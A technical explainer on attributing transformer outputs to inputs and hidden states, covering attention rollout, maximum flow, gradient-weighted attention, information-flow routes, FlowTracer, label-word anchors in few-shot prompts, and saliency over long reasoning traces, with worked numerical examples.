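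Maximum flow treats the weights as capacities and calculates the most that could pass from one node to another. A route can carry no more than its lowest-capacity link. When several routes share a link, their combined flow can't exceed that link's capacity, so adding up the routes' separate limits may overestimate the total. The calculation therefore needs a dedicated algorithm.

A graph with two layers and three tokens shows how the results differ. After the residual correction, the layer-2 state of token 3 has edges to the layer-1 states of tokens 1, 2 and 3 with weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. In layer 1, token 1 has an edge only to its own input, token 2 has edges to the inputs of tokens 1 and 2 with weights 0.4 and 0.6, and token 3 has edges to all three inputs with weights 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.

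| Input token | Rollout | Maximum flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.34 | 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.24 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.6 |

The rollout values add up to 1, but the flow values don't, because each token's flow is calculated separately, with the network's full capacity available to it. Rollout ranks token 3 clearly first, while maximum flow ties it with token 1. Abnar and Zuidema saw the same tendency in their models, where maximum flow spread importance over a set of tokens and rollout focused it more sharply.

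They tested both on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. To measure each word's importance independently, they replaced the words one at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the prediction. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and these changes over 2,000 sentences.

| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Maximum flow |
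|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention was the best of the three measures in the first layer, where each state still mostly represents a single word, and the worst in the higher layers, where states mix information from several words. The advantage of rollout and flow over raw attention was much smaller in DistilBERT, a pretrained model, when it classified the sentiment of film reviews. Abnar and Zuidema compared the measures with input gradients in that test, and all three had correlations of 0.09 to 0.14 at the last layer. The earlier good results may therefore depend on a small model and a task in which one noun determines the answer.

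According to Abnar and Zuidema, computation grows as d × n² for rollout and d² × n⁴ for maximum flow, where d is the number of layers and n is the number of tokens. With 48 layers and 33 tokens, these expressions come to about 52,000 for rollout and 2.7 billion for maximum flow. At 1,024 tokens, they come to about 50 million and 2.5 quadrillion. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) calls maximum flow too slow for large-scale evaluation, and *ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) calls it unfeasible. Rollout is fast enough for long prompts, but it has a problem with depth.

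### What happens to rollout in a deep model

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analysed how a rollout matrix changes as layers accumulate. They measure how much its rows differ with the Dobrushin coefficient κ, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows. It is 0 if all the rows are identical and 1 if some pair of rows has no overlap. When κ is small, every row is close to the average row, which is the matrix's column sums divided by the number of tokens. Rollout then gives nearly the same list of important inputs for every final state, so the only information left is in the column sums, which don't show which inputs contributed to which state.

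Biccari and colleagues' models predict a person's age from a table of blood measurements and other health data, with one token per variable. In the trained models, the rows became more alike with depth. The researchers note that this is not evidence of learning, because multiplying such matrices tends to make their rows more alike even without training. The variables with the largest column sums differed between trained and untrained models. The trained models' rankings agreed with those of a gradient-based attribution method on some of the top variables, but only weakly overall.

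The consequence is more severe in a decoder-only language model because the first token can attend only to itself, so its row in the rollout matrix is always (1, 0, …, 0). If all the rows become alike, they must all approach this one. By the definition of κ, the first token's share of every final state is at least 1 − κ.

Even a little attention to the first token is enough to cause this. Suppose each later position gives the first token 10% of its attention in each layer. The residual correction halves this to 5%, so each layer moves 5% of the remaining influence to the first token. After 48 layers, only 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 0.085 of the influence remains elsewhere, and rollout credits the first token with about 91%, whatever the prompt contains. Maximum flow also favours early tokens. Abnar and Zuidema, whose small model had no causal mask, warned about this bias and recommended first normalising for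 the number of positions each token can read.

Rollout also gives the same result for an input whichever class one wants to explain, as *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) notes. On the film-review prompt, it therefore can't distinguish what supported "Positive" from what supported "Negative". Deiseroth and colleagues give this as a reason why rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens.

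### Why edge scores should not be multiplied across layers

The obvious repair is to bring the target in by weighting attention with gradients before combining the layers. Chefer and colleagues do this. In each layer they multiply attention by its gradient, set negative values to zero and average over heads, which gives a matrix Ā. They start with R as the identity matrix and go up through the layers, replacing R each time with

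R + ĀR

After two layers, R is I + Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₂Ā₁. The product Ā₂Ā₁ is meant to represent routes that use a link in each layer. Multiplying the matrices is a problem because the gradient in each one already extends to the output. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (Cui, Fan and Chen, 2026) presents the same property as an advantage over rollout, since the gradient covers all later processing, including the nonlinear steps.

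A chain with one link per layer shows what goes wrong. Let an input x pass through weights a₁ and a₂, so the output is y = a₂a₁x. The edge scores are

layer 1: a₁ × ∂y/∂a₁ = a₁ × a₂x = y

layer 2: a₂ × ∂y/∂a₂ = a₂ × a₁x = y

Each score alone equals the route's whole contribution. The first score already includes a₂ through its gradient, and the second already includes a₁ through the first layer's output, so multiplying the scores counts both a₁ and a₂ twice. With a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 0.4 and x = 10, the route contributes 2, but the product of its scores is 4. With x = 1, it contributes 0.2, but the product is 0.04.

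*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (Cui and Fan, 2026) describes the fault in products of this kind. GAE is the method of Chefer and colleagues. Cui and Fan built a linear model with three tokens and three layers, and counted the residual connection as a link from each position to itself. In each layer, the signed scores added up to the model's output, 0.0955. They argue that if the output were a length in metres, each score would also be in metres, the product of two scores would be an area, and R would be adding lengths to areas and volumes.

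Yet the method has worked well in many published tests. Cui and Fan argue that this is because the products are usually too small to matter. In an image classifier run on 5,000 photographs, the average weighted attention value was about 0.00002, and only 4 of more than 2.3 billion values reached 1. When they removed image patches in order of importance, the full method and a plain sum over layers gave nearly the same results. But the products are not guaranteed to stay small. When they multiplied the inputs of the three-token model by 10,000, which leaves the relative contributions unchanged, the products dominated.

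Because the products are small, the method can also understate the influence of input tokens that reach the answer indirectly. In the answer's row of R, the single-layer terms contain only the links that the answer position reads directly. If information from "warm" reaches the last colon through "Positive", that route appears only in the products. When the products are negligible, the method credits "Positive" but hardly credits "warm", even if the edge from "warm" to "Positive" has a high score in its own layer.

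Multiplying gradient-weighted maps remains common. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025), for instance, multiplies the maps from the last several layers of models that generate text from images. *LeGrad* (2024), a method for image models, averages its gradient maps over the layers instead. A sum or an average avoids the mixed units, but the total still isn't the effect of removing all the links at once. In the chain above, the two scores add up to 2y, while cutting both links removes only y. This overcount arises when links lie one after another on the same route, so it doesn't affect sums over the links into one position.

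Finding influential hidden states doesn't require combining scores across layers. The score for an edge from "warm" to "Positive" in layer 3 already includes the edge's effect on the answer through every later route, and inflow and outflow use that score unchanged. The score doesn't show which later route the effect came through. To find that out, one would multiply measures of local transfer along the route and apply the gradient only once, at the end.

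### Information Flow Routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) traces routes with a local measure that needs no gradient. Its graph has two nodes for each position in each layer, one after the attention block and one after the MLP block. Attention links, residual connections and MLP blocks become edges, so the method gives the residual connection a weight instead of assuming that weight is one half.

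Each node is a sum of the vectors that arrive along its edges. Write y for the sum and z for one of the vectors. The contribution of z is the amount by which the total absolute size of the node's entries (its L1 norm) falls when z is taken away, or zero if it doesn't fall:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁, 0)

The importance of each edge is its vector's proximity divided by the total proximity of all the vectors arriving at the node. Suppose a residual vector (2, 1) and two attention vectors, (1.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), add up to (3, 1), which has an L1 norm of 4. Removing the residual vector leaves a norm of 1, so its proximity is 3. Removing the first attention vector leaves a norm of 2.5, so its proximity is 1.5. Removing the second raises the norm to 4.5, so its proximity is 0. The importances are 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

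For attention, Ferrando and Voita calculate a separate vector for each head and source position, using the transformed value vector times the attention weight, and then add the importances over heads. To find the routes, they work downwards from the answer:

1. Start with the final state at the last position.
2. Keep every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.04.
3. Move to the nodes at the lower ends of those edges and repeat, until no edges remain to follow.

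The nodes in the graph are hidden states at particular layers. They can be ranked by the number or total importance of the edges kept at each. This requires only one run of the model and no backward pass. However, the threshold affects MLP and attention edges unequally. An MLP block is a single edge, while an attention block is split among many, so MLP edges tend to have higher importances. Ferrando and Voita suggest that separate thresholds might help but did not test them.

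*Harmonic Circuit* avoids the threshold. It adds the contributions from different heads before scoring, and its search repeatedly takes the strongest edge available. The search begins with all the states at the last position and every edge into them from other tokens. Choosing an edge adds the source token's states below that layer to the graph, which makes their incoming edges available too. The order in which tokens enter the graph ranks them, and the search also records the layer of each chosen edge.

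Like the vector lengths of Kobayashi and colleagues, these contributions don't depend on the target. In the numerical example, the second attention vector gets an importance of zero because it points against the sum, but it could matter a great deal to the answer if later layers use that direction to suppress the wrong label. But the local importances don't include downstream effects, so multiplying them along a route doesn't count anything twice.

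### FlowTracer: from the question to the answer

A good intermediate state should receive information from the question and pass it on to the answer. Dong and colleagues' FlowTracer combines these requirements by following routes backwards from the answer and then forwards from the question.

Let W(i, k) be the average attention that token k gives to an earlier token i. FlowTracer first calculates h(i), the reachability of the answer from token i. Answer tokens have h = 1. For the others, working backwards through the text,

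h(i) = sum over k > i of W(i, k) × h(k)

This adds up the products of the weights along all routes from i to the answer, much as rollout does. A token that many others attend to has an h near zero if none of those others influence the answer.

The second step changes each edge into the share of i's answer-reaching influence that goes through k:

W′(i, k) = W(i, k) × h(k) / h(i)

By the definition of h(i), the new weights out of each token add up to 1, so nothing leaks into dead ends. Finally, FlowTracer divides one unit of flow equally among the question tokens and moves it forwards:

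f(k) = starting flow at k + sum over i < k of f(i) × W′(i, k)

The throughput f(k) is the share of the flow from question to answer that passes through token k.

Take four tokens, with the question at token 1 and the answer at token 4. The attention weights are W(1, 2) = 0.6, W(1, 3) = 0.3, W(1, 4) = 0.1, W(2, 3) = 0.5, W(2, 4) = 0.2 and W(3, 4) = 0.6. Going backwards:

h(4) = 1

h(3) = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

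h(2) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5

h(1) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.58

The new weights out of token 1 are 0.30/0.58 ≈ 0.52 to token 2, 0.18/0.58 ≈ 0.31 to token 3 and 0.10/0.58 ≈ 0.17 straight to the answer. Token 2 sends 0.6 of its flow to token 3 and 0.4 to the answer, and token 3 sends everything to the answer. Going forwards:

f(2) = 0.52

f(3) = 0.31 + 0.52 × 0.6 ≈ 0.62

f(4) = 0.17 + 0.52 × 0.4 + 0.62 ≈ 1

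| Token | Attention from later tokens | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (question) | 1.0 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| 4 (answer) | none | 1 | 1 |

More of the flow goes through token 3 than token 2, even though token 2 receives more attention from later tokens (0.7 versus 0.6) and would rank higher by column sums. Most of the attention to token 2 comes from token 3, which passes on the information from token 2 along with what it gets directly from the question.

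FlowTracer also avoids rollout's drift towards the first token. The first token can't receive flow from any earlier token, so its throughput is just its starting share, 1/50 in a question of 50 tokens. The drawback is that f does not measure the total strength of the connection between the question and the answer. If the answer's attention to each of tokens 1, 2 and 3 were ten times smaller, h(1), h(2) and h(3) would all shrink tenfold, but W′ and f would stay the same. A high throughput therefore means that a token carries much of whatever flow exists, even if the answer hardly depends on the question. Dong and colleagues found throughput more reliable for ranking tokens than as an exact weight.

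Averaging over layers is the method's main limitation for locating hidden states. Dong and colleagues average over the middle third of the layers, which worked better for them than using all of them. Each token then has a single node, so the method finds influential positions but not the layers at which their states matter. Averaging can also create routes that the model could not have used. For example, if token 3 attends to token 2 only in layer 12, and token 2 attends to token 1 only in layer 20, the averaged graph contains a route from token 1 through token 2 to token 3, even though the information from token 1 reaches token 2 too late to be passed on to token 3.

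The recursion works on any graph without cycles, including one with a node for each position at each layer. On that graph, it would give every hidden state its own throughput and rule out the impossible routes. The weights must describe local transfer, like the importances in Information Flow Routes, which also cover the residual connection. Edge scores are unsuitable because they already include downstream effects, and calculating h multiplies weights along each route, which would count those effects more than once.

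## A full worked case: label words in few-shot prompts

Wang and colleagues carried out the whole procedure on prompts like the film-review example. They scored the links, averaged the scores by group, tested the result by intervention and put it to use. They used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Both models are tiny by current standards, so the findings are best treated as historical, although later researchers have repeated parts of the work on newer models.

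The experiments used four classification datasets. SST-2 contains positive and negative film reviews, TREC sorts questions into six types, AGNews sorts news articles into four topics, and EmoC sorts dialogues into four emotions. Each prompt had one solved example per class, followed by the text to classify. The experiments used 1,000 test texts per dataset, and the results were averaged over five random seeds.

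### Three group averages

Let p₁, …, p_C be the positions of the label words, and q the last position, where the model gives its answer. Wang and colleagues sorted the links in each layer into three groups:

C_wp = links (p_k, j) with j < p_k, from earlier tokens into label words

C_pq = links (q, p_k), from label words into the answer position

C_ww = all other links (i, j) with j < i

For each group they took the mean edge score in layer l, where |C| is the number of links in the group:

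S_wp = (1 / |C_wp|) × sum over (i, j) in C_wp of edge[l](i, j)

S_pq = (1 / |C_pq|) × sum over (i, j) in C_pq of edge[l](i, j)

S_ww = (1 / |C_ww|) × sum over (i, j) in C_ww of edge[l](i, j)

In the film-review prompt, "Positive" has 10 tokens before it and "Negative" has 22, so C_wp, the set of links from earlier tokens to the label words, has 32 links. S_wp measures how much information the label words gather from those tokens, S_pq measures how much they pass to the answer, and S_ww is a baseline.

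In the early layers, S_wp was high and S_pq was low. In the deep layers, which Wang and colleagues count from around the middle of the model, S_pq was the largest of the three scores. S_wp and S_pq both usually exceeded S_ww. The pattern held on all four datasets, and also with two examples per class. Wang and colleagues concluded that label words act as "anchors" that collect information from the examples in the early layers and supply it to the answer position in the deep layers.

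Part of this pattern would appear in any decoder-only model. In the last layer, only links into the answer position affect the prediction, so S_wp is always zero there, and its fall towards the top layers is weak evidence. The low S_pq in the early layers is more informative, because the architecture allows the answer position to use label words there.

S_wp also doesn't show which earlier tokens the information came from. C_wp includes links to each label word from "Sentiment" and the colon before it, and links to "Negative" from the whole first example. If information reached each label word only from the colon before it, with a score of 0.16 for each link, S_wp would be 2 × 0.16 / 32 = 0.01. S_wp would also be 0.01 if all 32 links scored 0.01.

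### Cutting label words off from the text

To test the first half of the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues set the attention weights from label words to all earlier tokens to zero, either in the first five layers or in the last five. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen non-label words. They then measured label loyalty, the share of test texts for which the model still gave the same label. They also measured word loyalty, which compares the five most probable next words before and after the change by dividing the number of words on both lists by the number on either list.

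Word loyalty, the second measure, detects changes that the first misses. For one AGNews article, the uncut model's five most probable words were "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". After the cut in the first five layers, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". Word loyalty was therefore zero, but the model still chose the label "World" because it remained the most probable of the four topic names.

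Cutting off the label words in the first five layers changed the outputs strongly. Cutting them off in the last five layers had hardly any effect, as did cutting off random words. The comparison with random words is more convincing than the one with the last layers, because information that reaches a label word that late has few layers left in which to reach the answer. A stricter control would have cut off the colons or the word "Sentiment", which also appear in every example and may collect information too.

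Wang and colleagues repeated the test on LLaMA-33B with the labels "A" and "B" in place of "Negative" and "Positive". The two smaller models did little better than guessing with these labels, while LLaMA-33B reached 83.0% on SST-2 with eight examples per class. Cuts in early layers again had the larger effect, so the result doesn't depend on the labels describing the classes.

### Attention to label words and the model's answer

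The second half of the hypothesis is that information flows from the label words to the answer position in the deep layers. Wang and colleagues tested this without cutting any attention connections. For each layer, they added up the attention weights from the answer position to each label word across all heads, then checked how well these sums predicted the label the model chose.

Their measure was AUC-ROC. Take one text for which the model answered "Positive" and one for which it did not. The AUC-ROC for "Positive" is the probability that the first text has the larger attention weight on that word, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. It came close to 0.8 in the deep layers, averaged over the four datasets. They also computed a running share:

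R_l = sum over layers 1 to l of (AUC − 0.5) / sum over all layers of (AUC − 0.5)

In a four-layer model with values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, R_l would be 0, 0.17, 0.5 and 1. In the real models, R_l stayed near zero in the early layers and rose mostly in the middle and late layers. Wang and colleagues describe R_l as the contribution of the first l layers to the prediction, but it adds up correlations, so it can't show that attention in any layer caused the answer.

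The correlation could also arise because the prediction influences the attention. Suppose the model has already determined from the new review alone that the answer is "Positive". Its last position might then attend to the matching label word without using any information from it, and AUC-ROC would still be high. The masking experiment doesn't rule this out, because it blocked attention from the label words to the text but not from the answer position to the label words.

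Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, made the missing cut in Llama 3 8B. They used six classification datasets with four examples per prompt. Accuracy without any cut was 68.55%, and the table shows the change in accuracy after cutting one type of link in every layer.

| Links cut | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
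| Example text to the colon before its label | −30.60 |
| New text to the last colon | −28.38 |
| Colon before a label to that label word | −3.42 |
| Label words to the last colon | −10.22 |
| None, but with all examples removed from the prompt | −17.90 |

Cutting the same number of unrelated links lowered the score by less than two points in each case. The answer therefore depends on information read from label words. But removing the examples altogether lowered the score by 17.90 points, so some of their benefit must reach the answer by other routes.

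It is less clear which layers carry information from the label words to the answer position. Cutting the links from label words in only the lower half of the layers caused a 10.03-point drop, nearly as large as the drop from cutting them in every layer. Either Llama 3 8B transfers much of this information in earlier layers than GPT-2 XL does, or the transfer in its later layers depends on what the answer position has already received.

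The first row of the table shows how hard such numbers can be to interpret. Keeping the examples but blocking attention from the colons to them hurt performance more than removing the examples altogether, so the drop is larger than the gain the examples had provided. A prompt full of labels with little to connect them to the texts may mislead the model.

### Putting the label words to use

Wang and colleagues tried three applications. The first changes how strongly the answer position attends to each label word. After the softmax, they multiply the attention weight by a learned factor:

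new A(q, p_i) = exp(β_i) × A(q, p_i)

Each head in each layer has its own β for each label, which makes 48 × 25 × 2 = 2,400 numbers for GPT-2 XL on SST-2. They trained these on four additional solved examples per class and left the rest of the model unchanged. For a fair comparison, they also tested putting the additional examples in the prompt instead of training on them.

| Dataset | One example per class | Five per class | One per class, re-weighted |
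|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.28 | 64.75 | 90.07 |
| TREC | 57.56 | 60.40 | 60.92 |
| AGNews | 73.32 | 52.52 | 81.94 |
| EmoC | 15.44 | 9.80 | 41.64 |
| Average | 51.90 | 46.87 | 68.64 |

The AGNews prompts in the middle column had only three examples per class, because five would not fit.

Re-weighting changes the links that the masking experiment left alone, and the gains show that these links can change the answer. The gains don't show that the original model relied on them, since training may have changed what the links do. More than four-fifths of the total gain came from SST-2 and EmoC. The factor exp(β) resembles the constant term in a logistic regression, which raises or lowers the probability of a class for every input. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting a fixed preference for certain labels, which training a few parameters elsewhere in the model might also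 correct.

The second application is compression. Because of the causal mask, one can compute the examples' states once, keep only a few, and reuse them for every new text. Wang and colleagues kept the states of the label words and of the formatting, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", at every layer. They had first kept only the label words, but the model then favoured common words like "the" over any label.

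The table gives the results for GPT-J, averaged over the four datasets. The random sets keep the formatting states and replace the label words with an equal number of other words.

| What the model could read from the examples | Accuracy | Label loyalty | Word loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 56.82 | 100 | 100 |
| States of labels and formatting | 55.59 | 89.06 | 75.04 |
| States of formatting and random words | 31.51 | 49.03 | 2.16 |
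| The same, best of 20 random sets | 52.34 | 71.10 | 11.36 |
| Text of labels and formatting only | 40.83 | 53.45 | 43.85 |

Accuracy with the label states is only about three points higher than with the best random set, but the difference in label loyalty is much larger. With the label states, the model gave its original answer for 89% of the texts, compared with 71% for the random set, which Wang and colleagues chose because it had the highest label loyalty of the 20. A compressed prompt can reach similar accuracy by getting different texts right, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether it preserves the model's original behavior.

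The last row tests another possible explanation, that the label states help only by supplying the label names. Here the model processed the text of the labels and formatting without the examples. It had the same names, but accuracy was nearly 15 points lower than with the kept states. The kept states must therefore hold information from the examples. This comparison doesn't show whether that information is in the label words or the formatting, because the better condition included both.

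Compression was less successful on GPT-2 XL, where accuracy fell from 51.90 to 45.04. Across both models and all datasets, it made the models 1.1 to 2.9 times faster, with the largest gain on AGNews, which has the longest examples.

The third application is predicting which classes GPT-2 XL will confuse on TREC. If two label words have similar key vectors, they will get similar attention weights from the answer position, and the model may confuse their classes. The distances between the keys correctly identified "Description" and "Entity" as the most confused pair. This agrees with the anchor account, but classes with similar meanings might have similar keys and be hard to tell apart even if the model never used those keys to decide.

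### Whether label words are the main collectors

The token just before a label may collect more information about the text than the label word, which the anchor account singles out. Cho and colleagues tested whether texts whose hidden states were close together in Llama 3 70B were also close together in a separate model built to represent the meaning of sentences. Hidden states at the colon before the label matched the sentence model best, starting in the early layers, while those at the label word matched it poorly. They also found attention heads that copy information from the colon into the label word. These heads were about equally common when the label was wrong, so they seem to copy the text's representation whether or not the label fits it.

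In the film-review prompt, the colon at position 10 would therefore collect information from "warm" and "funny" first, and "Positive" at position 11 would then get a copy. But blocking the copy lowered Llama 3 8B's score by only 3.42 points, perhaps because the answer position can take the information directly from the colons. Cutting the links between colons also had a small effect, lowering the score by 1.56 points, as expected if each of the two routes can partly replace the other.

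Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, compared whole types of token. They divided the prompt into template tokens such as "Article:" and "Answer:", stopwords (punctuation and conjunctions), and content words (the rest of the example texts). When they hid a type, the model still processed the examples normally, but the test text could not attend to that type's states. The table gives average accuracy over six classification datasets, or three for Gemma 3. They report no Gemma 3 result with everything visible.

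| Model | Nothing hidden | Content hidden | Stopwords hidden | Template hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 33B | 81.6 | 80.1 | 77.3 | 48.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.6 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 40.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.2 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | not reported | 85.6 | 86.0 | 81.4 |

Hiding the content words had little effect, even though they are by far the most numerous. Llama 33B's accuracy was 80.1% when it could process the content words before they were hidden, but only 70.4% when they were deleted from the prompt. This suggests that other tokens already contained the useful information from the content words by the time they were hidden, as the anchor account predicts.

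Bai and colleagues always left the label words visible, citing the earlier work on anchors, so their experiment ranks only the other tokens. It doesn't show that template tokens matter more than label words. The content that was missing after deletion could have reached the answer through the labels, the template or the stopwords.

It's also unclear what the template states supply. Without them, Llama 2 13B's accuracy on AGNews fell from 82.8% to 0.5%. Guessing among the four topics would give about 25%, so the model had mostly stopped producing topic names. Wang and colleagues saw a similar failure when they discarded the formatting. Template states may be essential because they specify what sort of answer to give, even if they contain little about the particular examples.

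Bai and colleagues also replaced the template words "Article" and "Answer" with random strings, which lowered Llama 33B's average from 81.6% to 68.2%. Using different random strings in each example lowered it further, to 64.2%, so both the meaning of the template words and their repetition help. The first change alone lowered Llama 7B's average far more, from 74.8% to 15.5%.

### What the label states contain

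*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that each example's information moves to its answer position, and calls the resulting state a local task vector. Earlier researchers found a global task vector, a single state at the end of the prompt that can make a model perform the task when copied into a prompt with no examples. Zheng and colleagues argue that some tasks have only local task vectors, especially tasks whose rule becomes clear only from several examples.

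An earlier version of the paper, *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (2024), describes the experiments on LLaMA-7B. In one task, the model had to answer 1 for strings of six or more characters and 0 for shorter ones. The researchers used Wang and colleagues' score at layer 14 and found the strongest links between the examples' answers and the last position. They then copied the hidden states at those answers into a prompt whose examples had random answers.

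For strings of the letters a and b, this gave 66% accuracy, compared with 78% for a normal prompt and 50% for guessing. Copying the final state instead gave at most 61%. The answer states did better than the final state on four of the five tests. The exception was a test of whether a digit is at least 5, where they reached 60% and a final state averaged over many prompts reached 62%. The advantage is modest, and copying all the answer states recovered only part of the normal performance.

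In another experiment, the researchers tested what the answer states held by removing the directions that encode a string's length. This hurt accuracy in the early layers but had little effect around layer 13. By then, the information the model needed from the answer states was apparently closer to the rule than to the individual lengths.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far. It studies Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on short sentences from two classes, with mostly arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". It measures the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, and compares pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect.

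In Qwen, swapping the two labels throughout the prompt changed the margin by −7.18. Copying only the value vectors of the label words from the swapped prompt, in layers 21 to 29 of 36, reproduced 86% of this change. Replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class, while keeping the labels the same, changed the margin by −2.87. The keys of the label words in the same layers accounted for −2.35 of that. Replacing the example sentence with a different one of the same class had almost no effect (+0.08).

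A label word's state therefore holds both the label's identity and the class of the sentence before it. The class determines which label words the answer position attends to, and the answer position then copies their identity. The score of a text-to-label link can reflect both steps, because its gradient passes back through the keys as well as the values in later layers. The score of a label-to-answer link takes the attention weight as given.

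The two steps occur in the same order that Wang and colleagues found, but at different depths. In Llama-3.2-3B, the middle half of the layers stored nearly all of the class information in the label words, and the first quarter contributed almost nothing. In Qwen, about twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 wrote the class into the label words. Someone who ran the original test on these models and cut attention in only the first five layers might wrongly conclude that label words don't aggregate information.

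The number of heads involved also affects how to interpret the scores. *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models use the examples' pairings of text and label in a small fraction of their heads. Gao and Gao count about ninety heads that read label words among Qwen's 1,152. Disabling twenty of these lowered the margin by 0.74, but no single one accounted for more than 0.09. Another two dozen heads suppress the most recent label, and disabling them raised the margin by 1.39. Where such heads read the label word itself, their signed scores offset those of the helpful heads, so S_pq can understate how much the model uses the label words.

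Gao and Gao also measured how much of the answer comes from the examples. When the labels were natural words such as "animal" and "food", Qwen's margin averaged 5.40. Swapping the two words in the examples, so that following the examples meant going against the words' meanings, reduced it to 0.35. Half the sum of these margins, 2.87, comes from following the examples, and half the difference, 2.52, comes from the words' meanings. The meanings of labels like "Positive" and "Negative" probably help a model in a similar way, which would explain why it can often keep its answer after a cut that destroys what it learned from the examples.

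The same types of heads appeared in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B still used the 189 heads found in the base model. Keeping only those heads active at the answer position preserved 79% of the part of the margin that follows the examples. All of these results come from two-class tasks with at most twelve examples.

### Tasks without fixed labels

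Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested the anchor account on five tasks with open-ended answers: copying a word, capitalizing it, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming a person's sport. They kept only the links from each example's input to its output, from the outputs to the last position, and from the new input to the last position. For every other link between positions, they replaced the keys and values with ones from a prompt that had the same separators but random words.

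With only these links, Gemma-2 2B kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalization and capitals. Restoring some links between examples, such as those from one output to the next, raised all five tasks to at least 90% with ten examples. The links chosen on the 2B model also preserved at least 90% of accuracy in the 9B and 27B versions.

Bakalova and colleagues found that the separators between inputs and outputs were mostly dispensable. This seems to contradict Bai and colleagues because the two groups removed different things. Bai and colleagues hid the template states completely, while Bakalova and colleagues replaced them with states from a prompt with the same layout, so their models could still recognise the format and lost only what the separators had collected from the particular examples. Together, the results suggest that a model needs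 the template to produce the right kind of answer, and can often infer the task itself from the examples' outputs.

This changed when the examples were ambiguous. Verbs like "put" have the same present and past forms, so an example using one fits copying as well as it fits the past tense. With seven such verbs among ten examples, the full model was still right 95% of the time, but accuracy with only the basic set of links was 56%. Cutting just the separators' links lowered the full model's accuracy to 85%, so those links did carry useful information here. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the states of the unambiguous outputs with ones from a prompt with no ambiguous verbs, accuracy dropped drastically. Those states evidently must contain information about the ambiguous examples to outweigh them.

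The three group averages would describe such a prompt poorly. C_wp would combine links from one output to a later one with links from ordinary text to that later output. Links between the inputs of different examples fall into C_ww, where a few important ones would barely affect an average over hundreds.

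## Finding hubs in long reasoning traces

A few-shot prompt fits on one screen, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences. At that length, each layer has about 8.9 million links between different positions, and a map with one pixel per link would be wider than a 4K monitor. Xu and colleagues found that the differences between right and wrong solutions are spread over many tokens, so enlarging part of the map doesn't help much. Grouping the tokens by sentence reduces the map to a 144 by 144 grid, which a person can read.

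Another difficulty, besides length, is that written reasoning is discrete and non-differentiable, as Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thought Branches*. The model picks one token at a time and reads it back as input, but a gradient computed over the finished text treats these choices as fixed. If one sentence leads the model to write a second, and the second determines the answer, the gradient misses the first sentence's effect on the choice of the second.

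An example from Bogdan and colleagues shows that forcing a model to answer immediately after a sentence can miss that sentence's importance. Asked how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary, a model multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits (110). In its thirteenth sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching 19 rose sharply. Forcing it to answer right after that sentence shows no such benefit, because the benefit came from the calculation that followed.

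### Step-Saliency

Xu and colleagues' method, Step-Saliency, turns attention-times-gradient scores into a map of influence between reasoning steps. It takes a separate target for each generated token t, the loss on that token given everything before it:

L(t) = −log p(token t | earlier tokens)

I(t, k) = mean over heads of | A(t, k) × ∂L(t)/∂A(t, k) |

s(t, k) = I(t, k) / sum over k′ of I(t, k′)

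M(j, i) = mean of s(t, k) over all tokens t in step j and k in step i

The third line turns each token's scores into shares that add up to 1, and the fourth pools the shares into blocks, one for each step, one for the question and one for the final summary. The method uses punctuation, line breaks and the model's own markers to find the boundaries between steps. It keeps a separate map for each layer.

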